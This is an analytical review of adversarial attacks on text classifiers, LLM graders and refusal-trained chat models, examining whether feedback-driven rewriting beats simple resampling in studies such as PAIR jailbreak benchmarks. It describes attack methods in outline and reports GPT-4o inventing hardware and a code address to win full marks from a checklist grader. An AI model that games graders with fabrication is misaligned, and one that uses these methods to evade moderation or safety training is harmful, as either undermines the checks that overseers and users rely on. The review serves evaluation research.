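BERT-Attack uses about one query per word to rank the words before it tries any replacements. With a limit of 50 queries, it has none left for replacements once a text is longer than about 50 words, so exhaustive refinement is impractical for texts much longer than a sentence or two. Even 250 queries would not be enough to rank the words in an average Twitter thread.

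Przybyła and colleagues also tested BERT-Attack with a random word order, which frees all 50 queries for replacements. Its success rate against BERT rose from 0% to 11% on news articles but fell from 31% to 17% on the claims. Ranking 41 words leaves only nine queries for replacements, but the attack still succeeded more often than when it spent all 50 on words in random order. Information from unsuccessful queries is therefore valuable even when queries are limited, as long as the text is short enough to leave some for replacements.

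The paper gives success rates only for the 50-query limit. For limits of 10, 50, 100 and 250, it plots the BODEGA score averaged over all texts and classifiers. Both versions of TREPAT clearly led at 10 to 100 queries, and BeamAttack was ahead only at 250.

On a tight budget, whole rephrasings succeeded more often than rephrasings split into small edits. This held for all four kinds of text and all four classifiers tested, which included two sizes of Google's Gemma language model. On propaganda sentences, though, whole rephrasings kept less than half of the characters by the contest's measure, and they scored lower against BERT (0.16 compared with 0.23) despite succeeding more often. The test does not show which method would do better if both had to stay equally close to the original.

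Two linguists compared TREPAT's successful texts with those of the best older attack in each setting, without knowing which was which. Where they had a preference, they judged TREPAT better at keeping the meaning in 64–75% of cases, depending on the kind of text. For the claims, however, they found the older attacks' wording more natural 60% of the time. These judgements are relative, so they do not show how often TREPAT kept the meaning intact.

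TREPAT still needs the classifier's probability for each text, whereas a platform would normally reveal only whether it had accepted or rejected a post.

### Learning from failures on earlier texts

A failed attack on one text may still help with the next. In *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack*, Li and Yang (2022) store every query from earlier attacks and whether it changed the label. They train a logistic regression on this record to estimate which words tend to appear in successful attacks. For a new text, the attack ranks words by these estimates instead of querying the classifier about each one.

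They also use information from earlier replacements in the same text. When a replacement lowers the classifier's confidence, they subtract the old word's vector from the new word's to get a direction. For the next word, the attack tries only substitutes that lie in a similar direction. With the invented vectors from earlier, "funny" to "amusing" is a move of (0.6, −0.6). If "warm" to "tender" is (0.4, −0.3) and "warm" to "heated" is (−0.2, 0.5), the attack would try "tender" and could skip "heated".

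Li and Yang added both methods to TextFooler's greedy search and attacked BERT on 1,000 texts from each of three collections. The success rates in the table are calculated from the accuracies they report before and after the attack.

| Texts | Success: greedy, with learning | Queries per text: greedy, with learning | Words changed: greedy, with learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 84.5%, 84.7% | 1,134, 404 | 6.1%, 6.1% |
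| Yelp reviews | 93.1%, 97.2% | 827, 471 | 13.9%, 13.7% |
| AG News articles | 86.7%, 87.0% | 357, 188 | 22.0%, 26.6% |

Learning from earlier queries reduced the number needed by 43–64% but raised the success rate noticeably only on Yelp reviews. Most of the reduction came from the learned word ranking, which on its own lowered the average on film reviews from 1,134 queries to 430. These reviews average 215 words, so skipping one query per word can explain only about 215 of the 704 queries saved. The ranking presumably also led the attack to useful words sooner.

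Li and Yang report an even larger reduction in queries for a genetic algorithm. On film reviews, their variant needed 212 queries, compared with 6,493 for the original, and left the classifier with an accuracy of 13.6% rather than 45.7%. It also changed more words, 7.6% compared with 4.9%. This comparison is weaker, though, because they took the original's figures from another paper and ran their variant with different settings.

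The regression learns from both successful and failed queries, but Li and Yang did not test how much the failures contribute. They also did not use the ranking learned from later texts to re-attack the early texts that had survived, which would have shown whether the ranking can turn failed attacks into successes.

The XARELLO attack (Przybyła et al., 2024) uses reinforcement learning to find which changes work on a particular classifier. After this training, it needs far fewer queries for each new text, but the training may become less useful if the platform updates its classifier often.

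## Language models that rewrite their own failed attempts

TREPAT uses a language model to propose changes and a beam search to choose which ones to keep. An attacker can instead use the language model for both. The model rewrites the text, reads the classifier's output and writes a new version. A separate check, often a second language model, rejects versions whose meaning has changed. The attack ends when a version passes the check and fools the classifier, or when the attempts run out.

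Four studies tested language models that rewrite their own failed attacks on classifiers and automated graders. Only one also gave the attacking model the same number of attempts without feedback. In that study, feedback raised the success rate, but the gain was clearly larger than chance would explain on only one of four targets.

### Feedback in words

In the invented film review, replacing "warm" with "tender" and "funny" with "amusing" lowered the classifier's confidence in "positive" from 90% to 64%. An attacker with the gradient could estimate the effect of each further replacement. With only the confidence score, the attacker can tell that the two changes together helped, but not which one did. An attacker who sees only the label sees no change, because it is still "positive".

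A language model has to fill this gap with what it learned about language in training. It might rewrite the whole sentence in a flatter tone, on the assumption that the classifier reacts to any praise. One such rewrite can combine changes that a word-by-word search would need hundreds of queries to find. But the assumption may be wrong, and a label provides little information for correcting it.

The attack stops at its first success, so with yes-or-no feedback, every earlier version that kept the meaning got the same result: it failed to fool the classifier. Nine such failures give the language model nine texts to avoid, but no information about which came closest to succeeding. The feedback varies only if some versions fail for another reason, such as fooling the classifier but changing the meaning.

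Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same instructions usually produce a different text each time. An attacker can therefore resample by repeating the first instructions and ignoring the target's answers. Feedback is useful only if it works better than resampling.

### Explanations and plain verdicts

*From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of feedback. In its Dynamic Deceptor, one language model fills four roles. It suggests why the target classified the text as it did, turns this explanation into instructions for rewriting that particular text, follows them, and scores the new version's similarity to the original from 1 to 10. After a failure, the model explains what went wrong and revises the instructions. These explanations are guesses, since the attacker receives only the target's label.

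The Static Deceptor drops the explanations and tailored instructions. After each failure, the rewriting model receives feedback only on whether its text fooled the target and was similar enough to the original. Both attacks allow up to eight rounds of feedback.

Sultana and colleagues targeted GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, which they instructed to detect spam, hate speech, toxic comments or false political statements. In the main test, the same model served as target, attacker and similarity checker. The table shows success rates on texts that the target had classified correctly.

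| Texts | GPT-4o, dynamic | GPT-4o, static | Llama, dynamic | Llama, static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 51.5% | 25.3% | 63.5% | 74.0% |
| Other spam | 47.4% | 44.1% | 61.3% | 75.4% |
| Hate speech | 96.8% | 92.0% | 98.9% | 89.7% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 75.0% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
| False political statements | 65.5% | 63.1% | 100% | 100% |

On GPT-4o, explanations doubled the success rate on spam text messages but added at most 5 points elsewhere, and differences that small may be noise. In a separate table on similarity thresholds, Sultana and colleagues report 69% for toxic comments and 59.5% for political statements, apparently for the same dynamic attack at the same threshold. If these came from a second run, the success rate can shift by about 6 points between runs.

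On Llama, the static attack did better on both kinds of spam. But when the researchers read its successful messages, they found that Llama's similarity check had accepted many that were much shorter than the originals and kept only fragments of them. In another test, GPT-4o wrote and checked the texts while Llama remained the target. The dynamic attack's success rate then fell from 100% to 61% on political statements and from 86% to 53% on toxic comments. GPT-4o may have been a weaker attacker, but its stricter check probably explains part of the drop.

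None of these tests isolates the effect of the feedback loop. Both attacks use feedback, so comparing them shows only what explanations add to a plain verdict. Neither attack repeats its first instructions without feedback. Sultana and colleagues also note that the dynamic attack had considerable success before any feedback round.

Repeating the static attack might well have rivaled the dynamic attack at a lower cost. On GPT-4o, the dynamic attack cost $0.070 per text and the static one $0.015, so four static runs cost less than one dynamic run. If every spam message were equally hard, three independent static runs at 25.3% would succeed on 58% of them, more than the dynamic attack's 51.5%. Real messages differ in difficulty, which would lower the 58% figure, but testing repeated static runs would have been cheap.

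### Later attempts on the same statement

Comparing the success rate at the first attempt with the rate after the last shows how many initial failures later attempts turned into successes. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) gives both rates for one attacker. In the study, people and the language model Llama 3.3 attacked a classifier that separates true accounts of memorable events from invented ones. Each attacker could rewrite a statement up to ten times and, after each attempt, saw the classifier's label and confidence for that version and all earlier ones.

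Pfründer and colleagues used only statements that the classifier had labelled correctly with at least 80% confidence. After exclusions, they had 223 attacks by people and 278 by the model. They also asked the model to paraphrase the statements once, in a prompt that didn't mention deception or a classifier. The table gives the success rates.

| Aim of the attack | People, up to ten attempts | Model, up to ten attempts | Model, first attempt | Plain paraphrase, one attempt |
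|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make an invented account seem true | 52.7% | 90.6% | 53.8% | 35.4% |
| Make a true account seem invented | 52.2% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

The model attacked 160 invented accounts and failed on 74 of them at the first attempt. It later succeeded on 59 of those 74 (80%). Nine independent repeats might have succeeded as often, but the study did not test this.

The 80% may also be slightly too high. Pfründer and colleagues excluded 52 of the model's attacks because at least one version was more than 20 words shorter than the original. A longer series of attempts has more chances to include such a version, so the exclusions may have removed more failures than successes.

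On true accounts, the feedback seems to have barely helped the model. Its first attempts failed on all 118, and a little over 1,000 further attempts succeeded on five. That is about 0.5% per attempt, compared with 0.8% for a single plain paraphrase. The confidence score should have indicated that the approach was not working, but the model did not produce a better one.

The wording of the rewrites suggests why. Whichever label it was aiming for, the model added perceptual, contextual and emotional detail and removed words about thinking. These changes make an account look true to the classifier. People changed the same features in opposite directions depending on their aim, and did about equally well with both labels. Pfründer and colleagues suggest that training language models to be honest and helpful may have left them without a usable representation of how deceptive accounts sound. The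 study tested only one classifier and one set of instructions, so other instructions might work better. Llama 3.3, from 2024, was a more effective attacker overall than the newer Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 models.

### Averages over successful attacks

Among successful attacks, the first success came at attempt 3.34 on average for people and 2.02 for the model. The difference was not significant after controlling for the aim of the attack and the difficulty of each statement. Of the model's 150 successes, 145 were on invented accounts, which were easy for it. The model succeeded at the first attempt in 86 of the 150 cases, and at attempt 3.4 on average in the other 64.

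Such averages are of little use for studying survivors because they leave out every attack that never succeeded. Suppose one attacker succeeds on five of ten texts at the first attempt and never on the rest, so its average is 1. A second attacker also succeeds on those five at the first attempt, and on the other five at attempt 8. It is plainly better, but its average is 4.5.

The same problem affects the study's chart of the classifier's confidence by attempt, which covers only successful attacks by people. Confidence in the original label fell with each attempt, and Pfründer and colleagues take this to show that people learned from their attempts. They may have, but confidence would fall over the course of successful attacks even if they hadn't.

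Suppose each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, failed versions leave the classifier at 80% confidence, and successful ones bring it to 40%. Suppose also that the chart includes only attacks that succeed within ten attempts. Of these attacks, 22% succeed at attempt 1, so the average confidence is 71%. Of those still running at attempt 9, 56% succeed, and the average is 58%. Any attack that reaches attempt 10 must succeed there to be included, so the average is 40%. The decline comes entirely from selecting successful attacks. To show whether attackers learn, the chart would have to include failed attacks too.

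### Ten queries with and without feedback

*Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) includes the missing comparison with repetition. The targets were four fact-checking systems that search for evidence on a political claim and then judge it true or false. The attacker saw only this judgement and had ten queries per claim.

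One copy of GPT-4o rewrote the claim. After a failure, a second copy read the failed version and the results of the checks, then revised the first copy's instructions. The first copy always started from the original claim. In this report's terms, the attack is therefore a series of restarts that use information from earlier failures, not refinement of the failed text.

Bethany and colleagues tested three versions of the attack, each with a budget of ten queries. In the first, which they call non-iterative, the instructions never changed, so it was in effect resampling. In the second, the revising copy saw only the latest failed attempt, and in the third it saw all of them.

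| Target | Same instructions each time | Revised after the latest failure | Revised after all failures | Gain from full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICL (web search, Qwen2-VL-72B) | 20.1% | 25.0% | 30.4% | 10.2 points |
| Verifact (web search, GPT-4o-mini) | 35.9% | 39.6% | 40.3% | 4.4 points |
| Perplexity (commercial web-search model) | 14.6% | 18.1% | 20.0% | 5.4 points |
| ClaimBuster (older, word matching) | 95.0% | 93.1% | 97.0% | 2.0 points |

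Repetition alone achieved most of the success on every target. It accounted for two-thirds of the full-history attack's 30.4% success rate on ICL and almost nine-tenths of its success rate on Verifact. Feedback still helped on all four targets when the model saw the full history. On ICL, the full-history attack must have succeeded on at least 13% of the claims on which ten attempts with fixed instructions had failed.

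It is unclear whether the smaller gains are real. The published rates are consistent with being calculated over only the claims that each system judged correctly before the attack, about 300 to 430 per target. If the versions are treated as separate samples of that size, the 95% margin of error for the gain is about 6 points on ICL, 7 on Verifact, 5 on Perplexity and 3 on ClaimBuster. Only the gain on ICL is well outside its margin. The versions attacked the same claims, so a claim-by-claim comparison would be more precise, but Bethany and colleagues do not report one. They also ran each version only once, and the margins do not include variation between runs caused by randomness in the language model's output.

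They conclude that feedback helps most against the most robust systems. The order of the gains only partly supports this, since Perplexity was the hardest target but its gain was about half of ICL's. On ClaimBuster, revising from only the latest failure did slightly worse than repetition, though that may be chance.

The full-history attack reached 60–75% of its final success within four attempts. Bethany and colleagues see this as a sign that the attack first explores widely and then exploits what it has found. But resampling also succeeds mostly in early attempts when some claims are much easier than others.

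Older word-substitution attacks succeeded on at most 3.9% of claims against the three modern systems. These attacks need probabilities, which the three systems do not reveal, so Bethany and colleagues ran them on a stand-in classifier and then tried the altered claims on the real systems. The fixed-instruction attack is the better baseline because it queried the real systems directly.

### Rewrites that change the right answer

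A high success rate may mean that the attack has changed the text's correct label, as in the contest on misinformation classifiers. Sultana and colleagues found this problem in their own results. In successful attacks, the model replaced an insult in a hateful tweet with "this person" and removed the swearing from a toxic comment. It also changed a false statement that a congressman was responsible for a loan guarantee into a statement that he had supported it. The classifier may be right to change its label in such cases.

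All of the attack's successful hate speech examples also fooled a separate classifier. Sultana and colleagues present this as strong transfer, but we would expect the same result if the texts were no longer hateful.

Bethany and colleagues used stricter checks. Each rewrite had to pass two measures of similarity, a check by GPT-4o that the core claim was unchanged, and a test of grammar and readability. They set the similarity thresholds using human judgements of 200 pairs of claims, but no human judged the successful rewrites. GPT-4o also wrote the texts it later checked.

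Successful rewrites were longer and harder to read than the originals, and more often contained words such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially". Adding such a word can change the verdict of a fact-check, since it can be true that a senator reportedly took a bribe even if he didn't take one. When another model simplified the rewrites and removed these qualifiers, success against ICL fell from 30% to 11%. The qualifiers may have confused the system or made some claims more defensible, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

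The study of invented memories largely avoids this difficulty. Its correct labels depend on whether the event happened to the writer, so paraphrasing an invented account doesn't change its label. The rewritten account still has to tell the same story, so Pfründer and colleagues asked 349 people whether the versions followed realistically from a summary of the original. The model's versions scored as well as the originals, but those written by people scored lower, and the researchers dropped the 70 worst before calculating the success rates.

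### A grader that explains its objections

A grader that explains its scores gives an attacker far more information than one that returns only a label. In 2024, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS let authors try an assistant based on GPT-4, which read a paper and the authors' answers to a 15-question checklist. For each question, it commented on the authors' justification and gave a score that amounted to a pass or a request for improvement. Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues tested whether authors could raise these scores without improving their papers in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024).

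GPT-4o received the assistant's comments on 234 papers and revised the justifications for up to three rounds, without changing the papers. For each question, the attack kept the highest-scoring version. Average scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions.

The assistant's randomness could have produced part of such a gain. Authors submitted 40 papers twice, and when they left an answer and its justification unchanged, the assistant's verdict still improved 7% of the time and worsened 12% of the time. Some authors may have edited the paper between submissions. Still, an attacker who submits the same text several times and keeps the best score will probably benefit from luck. Goldberg and colleagues therefore graded each selected justification three more times and used those scores. Bethany and colleagues do not report a similar check, although their targets also use language models and three of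 them search the web. Submitting each original claim ten times would have shown how often those systems err without rewriting.

Goldberg and colleagues then compared budgets of one, two and three rounds. Scores on the first three questions rose clearly with more rounds. Scores on the last question, about ethical approval for research with human participants, did not improve even after three rounds. The researchers call the effect of extra rounds inconsistent and think their attack may have been too simple. Even the one-round attack used feedback, because the model had already read the assistant's comments on the authors' own justification. The researchers did not test three rewrites without the comments, so the gains on the first three questions could come from the extra attempts alone.

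The attack also didn't check whether the new justifications were true. In some, GPT-4o described computer hardware that appeared nowhere in the paper, and in others it made up a web address for the code. The assistant gave these justifications full marks. It had told the attacker in its comments which information was missing, and inventing that information was the easiest way to address the comments.

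## Revising against starting again: tests on models trained to refuse

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an attack that gets such a model to comply. To compare jailbreaks, researchers run each one on a fixed list of harmful requests and report the share on which it succeeded. In many of these attacks, a language model reads the refusal and revises the request, much as in the attacks on classifiers and graders.

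The gain from revising is harder to measure here than on a classifier, for two reasons. There is no correct label to compare the answer with, so a judge, usually another language model, has to decide whether the target complied. The target may also answer an identical request differently each time, as the checklist assistant did, so each revision after a refusal gives the attacker another chance at a different answer, even if the revision improved nothing.

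A fair comparison therefore gives an attacker who never revises as many draws as one who does. Published comparisons often give the two unequal numbers of draws, which Chouldechova and colleagues liken to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

### Five streams and one stream

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, varied the number of attempts for two attacks on Vicuna-7B, a small open model, using 50 requests. One attack rewrites the request in streams of up to five revisions, each informed by earlier attempts. The other puts every request into the same text, which it never revises. A larger language model, Qwen3-30B, scored how specific and convincing each answer was.

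| Attack | Original test | Success | Changed test | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | 5 streams of up to 5 revisions | 64% | 1 stream of up to 5 revisions | 16% |
| Fixed text | 1 response | 32% | 5 responses | 66% |

In the original test, rewriting had a success rate 32 points higher than the fixed attack, but it could draw up to 25 responses from the target while the fixed attack could draw only one. When each attack could draw at most five, rewriting's success rate was 50 points lower.

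The rewriting attack could make up to five revisions in a row in both tests, and only the number of streams changed. If one stream succeeds on 16% of requests and all requests are equally hard, five independent streams will succeed on 1 − 0.84^5, or 58%. The observed 64% is only three requests more, so most of the attack's original score could have come from starting five times. This estimate is rough because there were only 50 requests. A measured 16% is compatible with a true rate of about 8% to 29%, and five streams would then succeed on between a third and four-fifths of equally hard requests.

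The comparison does not show what the revisions contributed within a stream, but another result in the paper gives little sign that they helped. A single unmodified request, with one response, succeeded on 24% of the list, compared with 16% for a whole stream, a difference of four requests that may be due to chance. The way the streams were steered may also have contributed to the difference. Vicuna wrote the revisions and checked its own answers for refusals, so a stream could probably end on an answer that was not a refusal but that Qwen3 rated useless. In the five-stream test, 98% of requests received at least one answer without a stock refusal phrase, but Qwen3 counted only 64% as successes.

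Drawing four more responses to the fixed attack, without any feedback, raised its success rate from 32% to 66%. If all the requests had been equally hard, the rate would have reached 85%, so some requests were probably much harder than others.

Nguyen and colleagues did not compare five streams of five revisions with 25 separate first revisions, which would measure the value of depth. They caution that their changed test did not fully equalise the two budgets, because the limit of five applies only to the target's responses and the rewriting attack makes further calls to write and check its revisions. Cutting the streams from five to one reduced both the starting points and the responses, so the test cannot separate their effects. They ran the experiment once and do not claim that a second run would show the same difference. A 50-point gap is unlikely to vanish, but its size could change.

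### A hundred unchanged requests

Nguyen and colleagues recommend comparing an attack that is allowed five answers per request with sending the unchanged request five times, as well as once. They also suggest plotting success against the number of attempts to show what each further attempt adds.

They tested simple repetition on another small model, Llama 2-7B. Qwen3 counted no successes with one response per unchanged request, but with 100 responses per request it counted at least one success on half of the 50 requests. The rewriting attack, with up to 25 responses, had succeeded on none of them.

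That doesn't show that repetition beats revision on Llama 2, because repetition had at least four times as many responses. The judge also seems to have scored only the last answer from each of the rewriting attack's five streams. If all requests were equally hard, a 50% success rate over 100 responses would mean each response had about a 0.7% chance of success. At that rate, five responses per request would succeed on about one or two of the 50 requests, so a result of zero is unsurprising.

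More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly passes 1% of failed answers, and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of passing at least one of 100 failed answers to a request. One of the researchers read the Llama answers and estimated a success rate of about 42%, though without formal criteria. Most of the 50% success rate is therefore probably real, but results from a revising attack with many attempts need the same check.

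The choice of judge can matter more than the number of attempts. One of the eight attacks in the study had an average success rate of 96% across three models when a program only checked the answers for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when Qwen3 scored them.

### Counting the computation

Equal numbers of responses can hide large differences in cost. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measure an attacker's effort in floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. For one pass through a language model, they use the approximation

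operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

where a token is a word or part of a word. A model with 8 billion parameters that processes 250 tokens performs about 4 trillion operations. Computing a gradient adds a backward pass, which costs about twice as much as the forward one.

The total computation for an attack includes that used by the target model, the judge and any model that writes revisions. Counting stops when the attack succeeds on a request or runs out of steps. Ehghaghi and colleagues average these totals over all requests and plot the success rate against the average. They summarise each curve by the computation at which the attack first succeeds on half the requests, and by an efficiency score that is higher when the attack succeeds with less computation.

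In one comparison, Ehghaghi and colleagues tested an attack that revises its requests against one that makes repeated random attempts. The revising attack, PAIR, uses a language model to rewrite the request based on the target's last answer and the judge's verdict. The other attack picks one of eight ready-made wrappers at random at every step, without using the results of earlier steps. Each attack had up to ten steps on 200 requests, and the researchers repeated every test with ten random seeds. In the table, the Tulu 3 rows follow one model through successive stages of training.

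| Target | Success in 10 steps: revising | Success in 10 steps: random wrappers | Trillion operations to reach 50%: revising | Trillion operations to reach 50%: random wrappers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, base model | 100% | 100% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after training on example answers | 42% | 50% | never | 52.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after preference training | 75% | 67% | 79.9 | 40.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after reinforcement learning | 79% | 90% | 72.4 | 25.7 |
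| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 99% | 99% | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 97% | 98% | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 97% | 94% | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 98% | 86% | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | 75% | 83% | 44.8 | 24.5 |

After ten steps, revising had the higher success rate on three models, random wrappers had the higher rate on four, and they tied on two. Random wrappers reached a 50% success rate with less computation on all nine models. Revising needed 1.2 to 2.8 times as many operations on eight of them and never reached 50% on the ninth. On Qwen3 4B, the better attack depends on whether the attacker is limited by queries or by computation. Revising's success rate within ten queries was 12 percentage points higher, but it needed about 1.5 times as much computation to reach 50%.

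This isn't a clean test of revising against resampling, because the wrappers are not repeats of PAIR's own first attempt. They may be better openings, and eight different ones offer more variety than a single opening repeated ten times. A clean test would have PAIR's attacking model write ten first revisions without seeing any of the target's answers.

The judging may also have favoured PAIR. The judge was given the revised request instead of the original, so it could not detect changes in meaning between them. In one of the paper's examples, by the tenth step the request had become a harmless question about sharing open-source software, but the judge still counted the answer as unsafe. Attacks that rewrite text to fool classifiers had the same problem when the rewriting changed the text's correct label.

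The absolute figures are doubtful too. Ehghaghi and colleagues report that the judge's input averages about 2,000 tokens. By their own formula, one reading by their 8-billion-parameter judge would then take 32 trillion operations, more than most of the totals in the table. If the judge does use that much computation, a step of PAIR and a step with a random wrapper require more similar amounts than they appear to in the table, and PAIR's disadvantage would shrink.

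Counting operations instead of steps makes the most difference for attacks that use gradients, because a count of steps would treat one step of each attack as the same effort. The study also tested a gradient attack that evaluates 128 candidate changes per step. On Tulu 3 after reinforcement learning, this attack needed 504 trillion operations to reach 50%, about seven times as many as PAIR and twenty times as many as random wrappers. The number of operations it needed also rose twentyfold between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, while the number for random wrappers rose less than threefold.

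### Discounting later successes

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, count queries to the target instead of computation. They argue that every query gives a deployed system another chance to detect the attack and intervene. Their score for request i is

Zᵢ = max( 0, Sᵢ − c · (Kᵢ / N)² )

Sᵢ is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. Kᵢ is the number of queries after the first, N is the maximum number of those queries allowed, and c sets the size of the penalty. Menon and Cheng use c = 0.2, so a success on the first query scores 1, one halfway through the budget scores 0.95, and one on the last query scores 0.80. Failures score 0. The attack's overall score is the average over all requests.

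They tested three attacks on 100 requests and three small open models. In the table, the first figure in each pair is the ordinary success rate and the second is the discounted score. The last attack rewords the request once and makes a single query, so it has no discount.

| Target | Gradient-based, 250 steps | PAIR, 20 steps | Single rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 54.0%, 45.3% | 17.0%, 13.6% | 16.2% |
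| Mistral-7B | 46.0%, 39.0% | 31.0%, 24.8% | 25.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | 53.0%, 45.1% | 60.0%, 48.0% | 60.8% |

On Mistral, PAIR succeeded on 31% of requests and the single rewording on 25%. The discount lowers PAIR's score to 24.8%, which puts the single rewording just ahead. This reversal depends on the chosen penalty, since PAIR would score 25.1% and stay ahead with c = 0.19. The original difference of six successes in 100 requests could also be due to chance.

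All three of PAIR's discounted scores are exactly 0.8 times its ordinary success rate. Every success therefore received the full penalty, as if it had come on the last permitted query. Menon and Cheng describe a rule that ends an attack at its first success, but they report that PAIR used all 20 iterations in their experiments. If PAIR had stopped at its first success, and every success on Mistral had come on the fifth query, its discounted score there would have been just under 31%. The penalty in the table seems to reflect how many queries PAIR ran rather than how many it needed to succeed.

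The discount also depends on each attack's own query limit. Ten extra queries lower the score for a success by 0.05 when the limit is 20, but by only 0.0003 when it is 250. An attack with a high limit can therefore make many more queries than PAIR and still lose less of its score, although the target system has had more chances to detect it.

Using fewer queries also doesn't show whether the revisions helped. On Mistral, the single rewording succeeded on 25% of requests with one query. If all requests were equally hard, two independent tries would succeed on 44%, more than PAIR did with 20 queries. Real requests vary in difficulty, so two tries would probably succeed on fewer, but Menon and Cheng did not test the single rewording with more than one query.

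### Repeating the first attempt

A researcher can estimate the missing baseline without running a long series of repeats. The researcher runs the revising attacker many times on each request and records how often its first attempt succeeds. If 3 of 20 first attempts succeed on a request, ten independent repeats would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.85^10, or about 80%. The researcher calculates this probability for each request, averages the results, and compares the average with the attacker's actual success rate after ten turns of revising.

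On average, this estimate slightly understates how often repetition succeeds. A request with a true success rate of 2% has a 67% chance of showing no success in 20 first attempts, and the calculation then sets its success rate to zero. Ten actual repeats would have an 18% chance of at least one success.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google study (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), used this kind of baseline. It found that independent repeats of an automated attacker's first attempt outperformed the same attacker revising its attempts over an equal number of turns.

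Some studies without a repetition baseline report the step at which attacks succeeded. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) found that the successes of iterative attacks on three commercial models were concentrated in the first steps.

The number of new successes can fall at each step whether or not revising works. Suppose an attack succeeds on eight requests at the first step, four at the second and two at the third. There may have been 16 vulnerable requests, each with a 50% chance of success at every attempt. In that case, the numbers fell only because fewer vulnerable requests were left.

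But the first attempt may always succeed on eight of the 16 requests and always fail on the other eight, however often it is repeated. If each revision then succeeded on half of the remaining requests, the counts would again be eight, four and two, and every success after the first step would be due to revising. Repeating the first attempt on the eight requests where it failed would distinguish the two cases, because it would succeed on about four of them in the first case and on none in the second.
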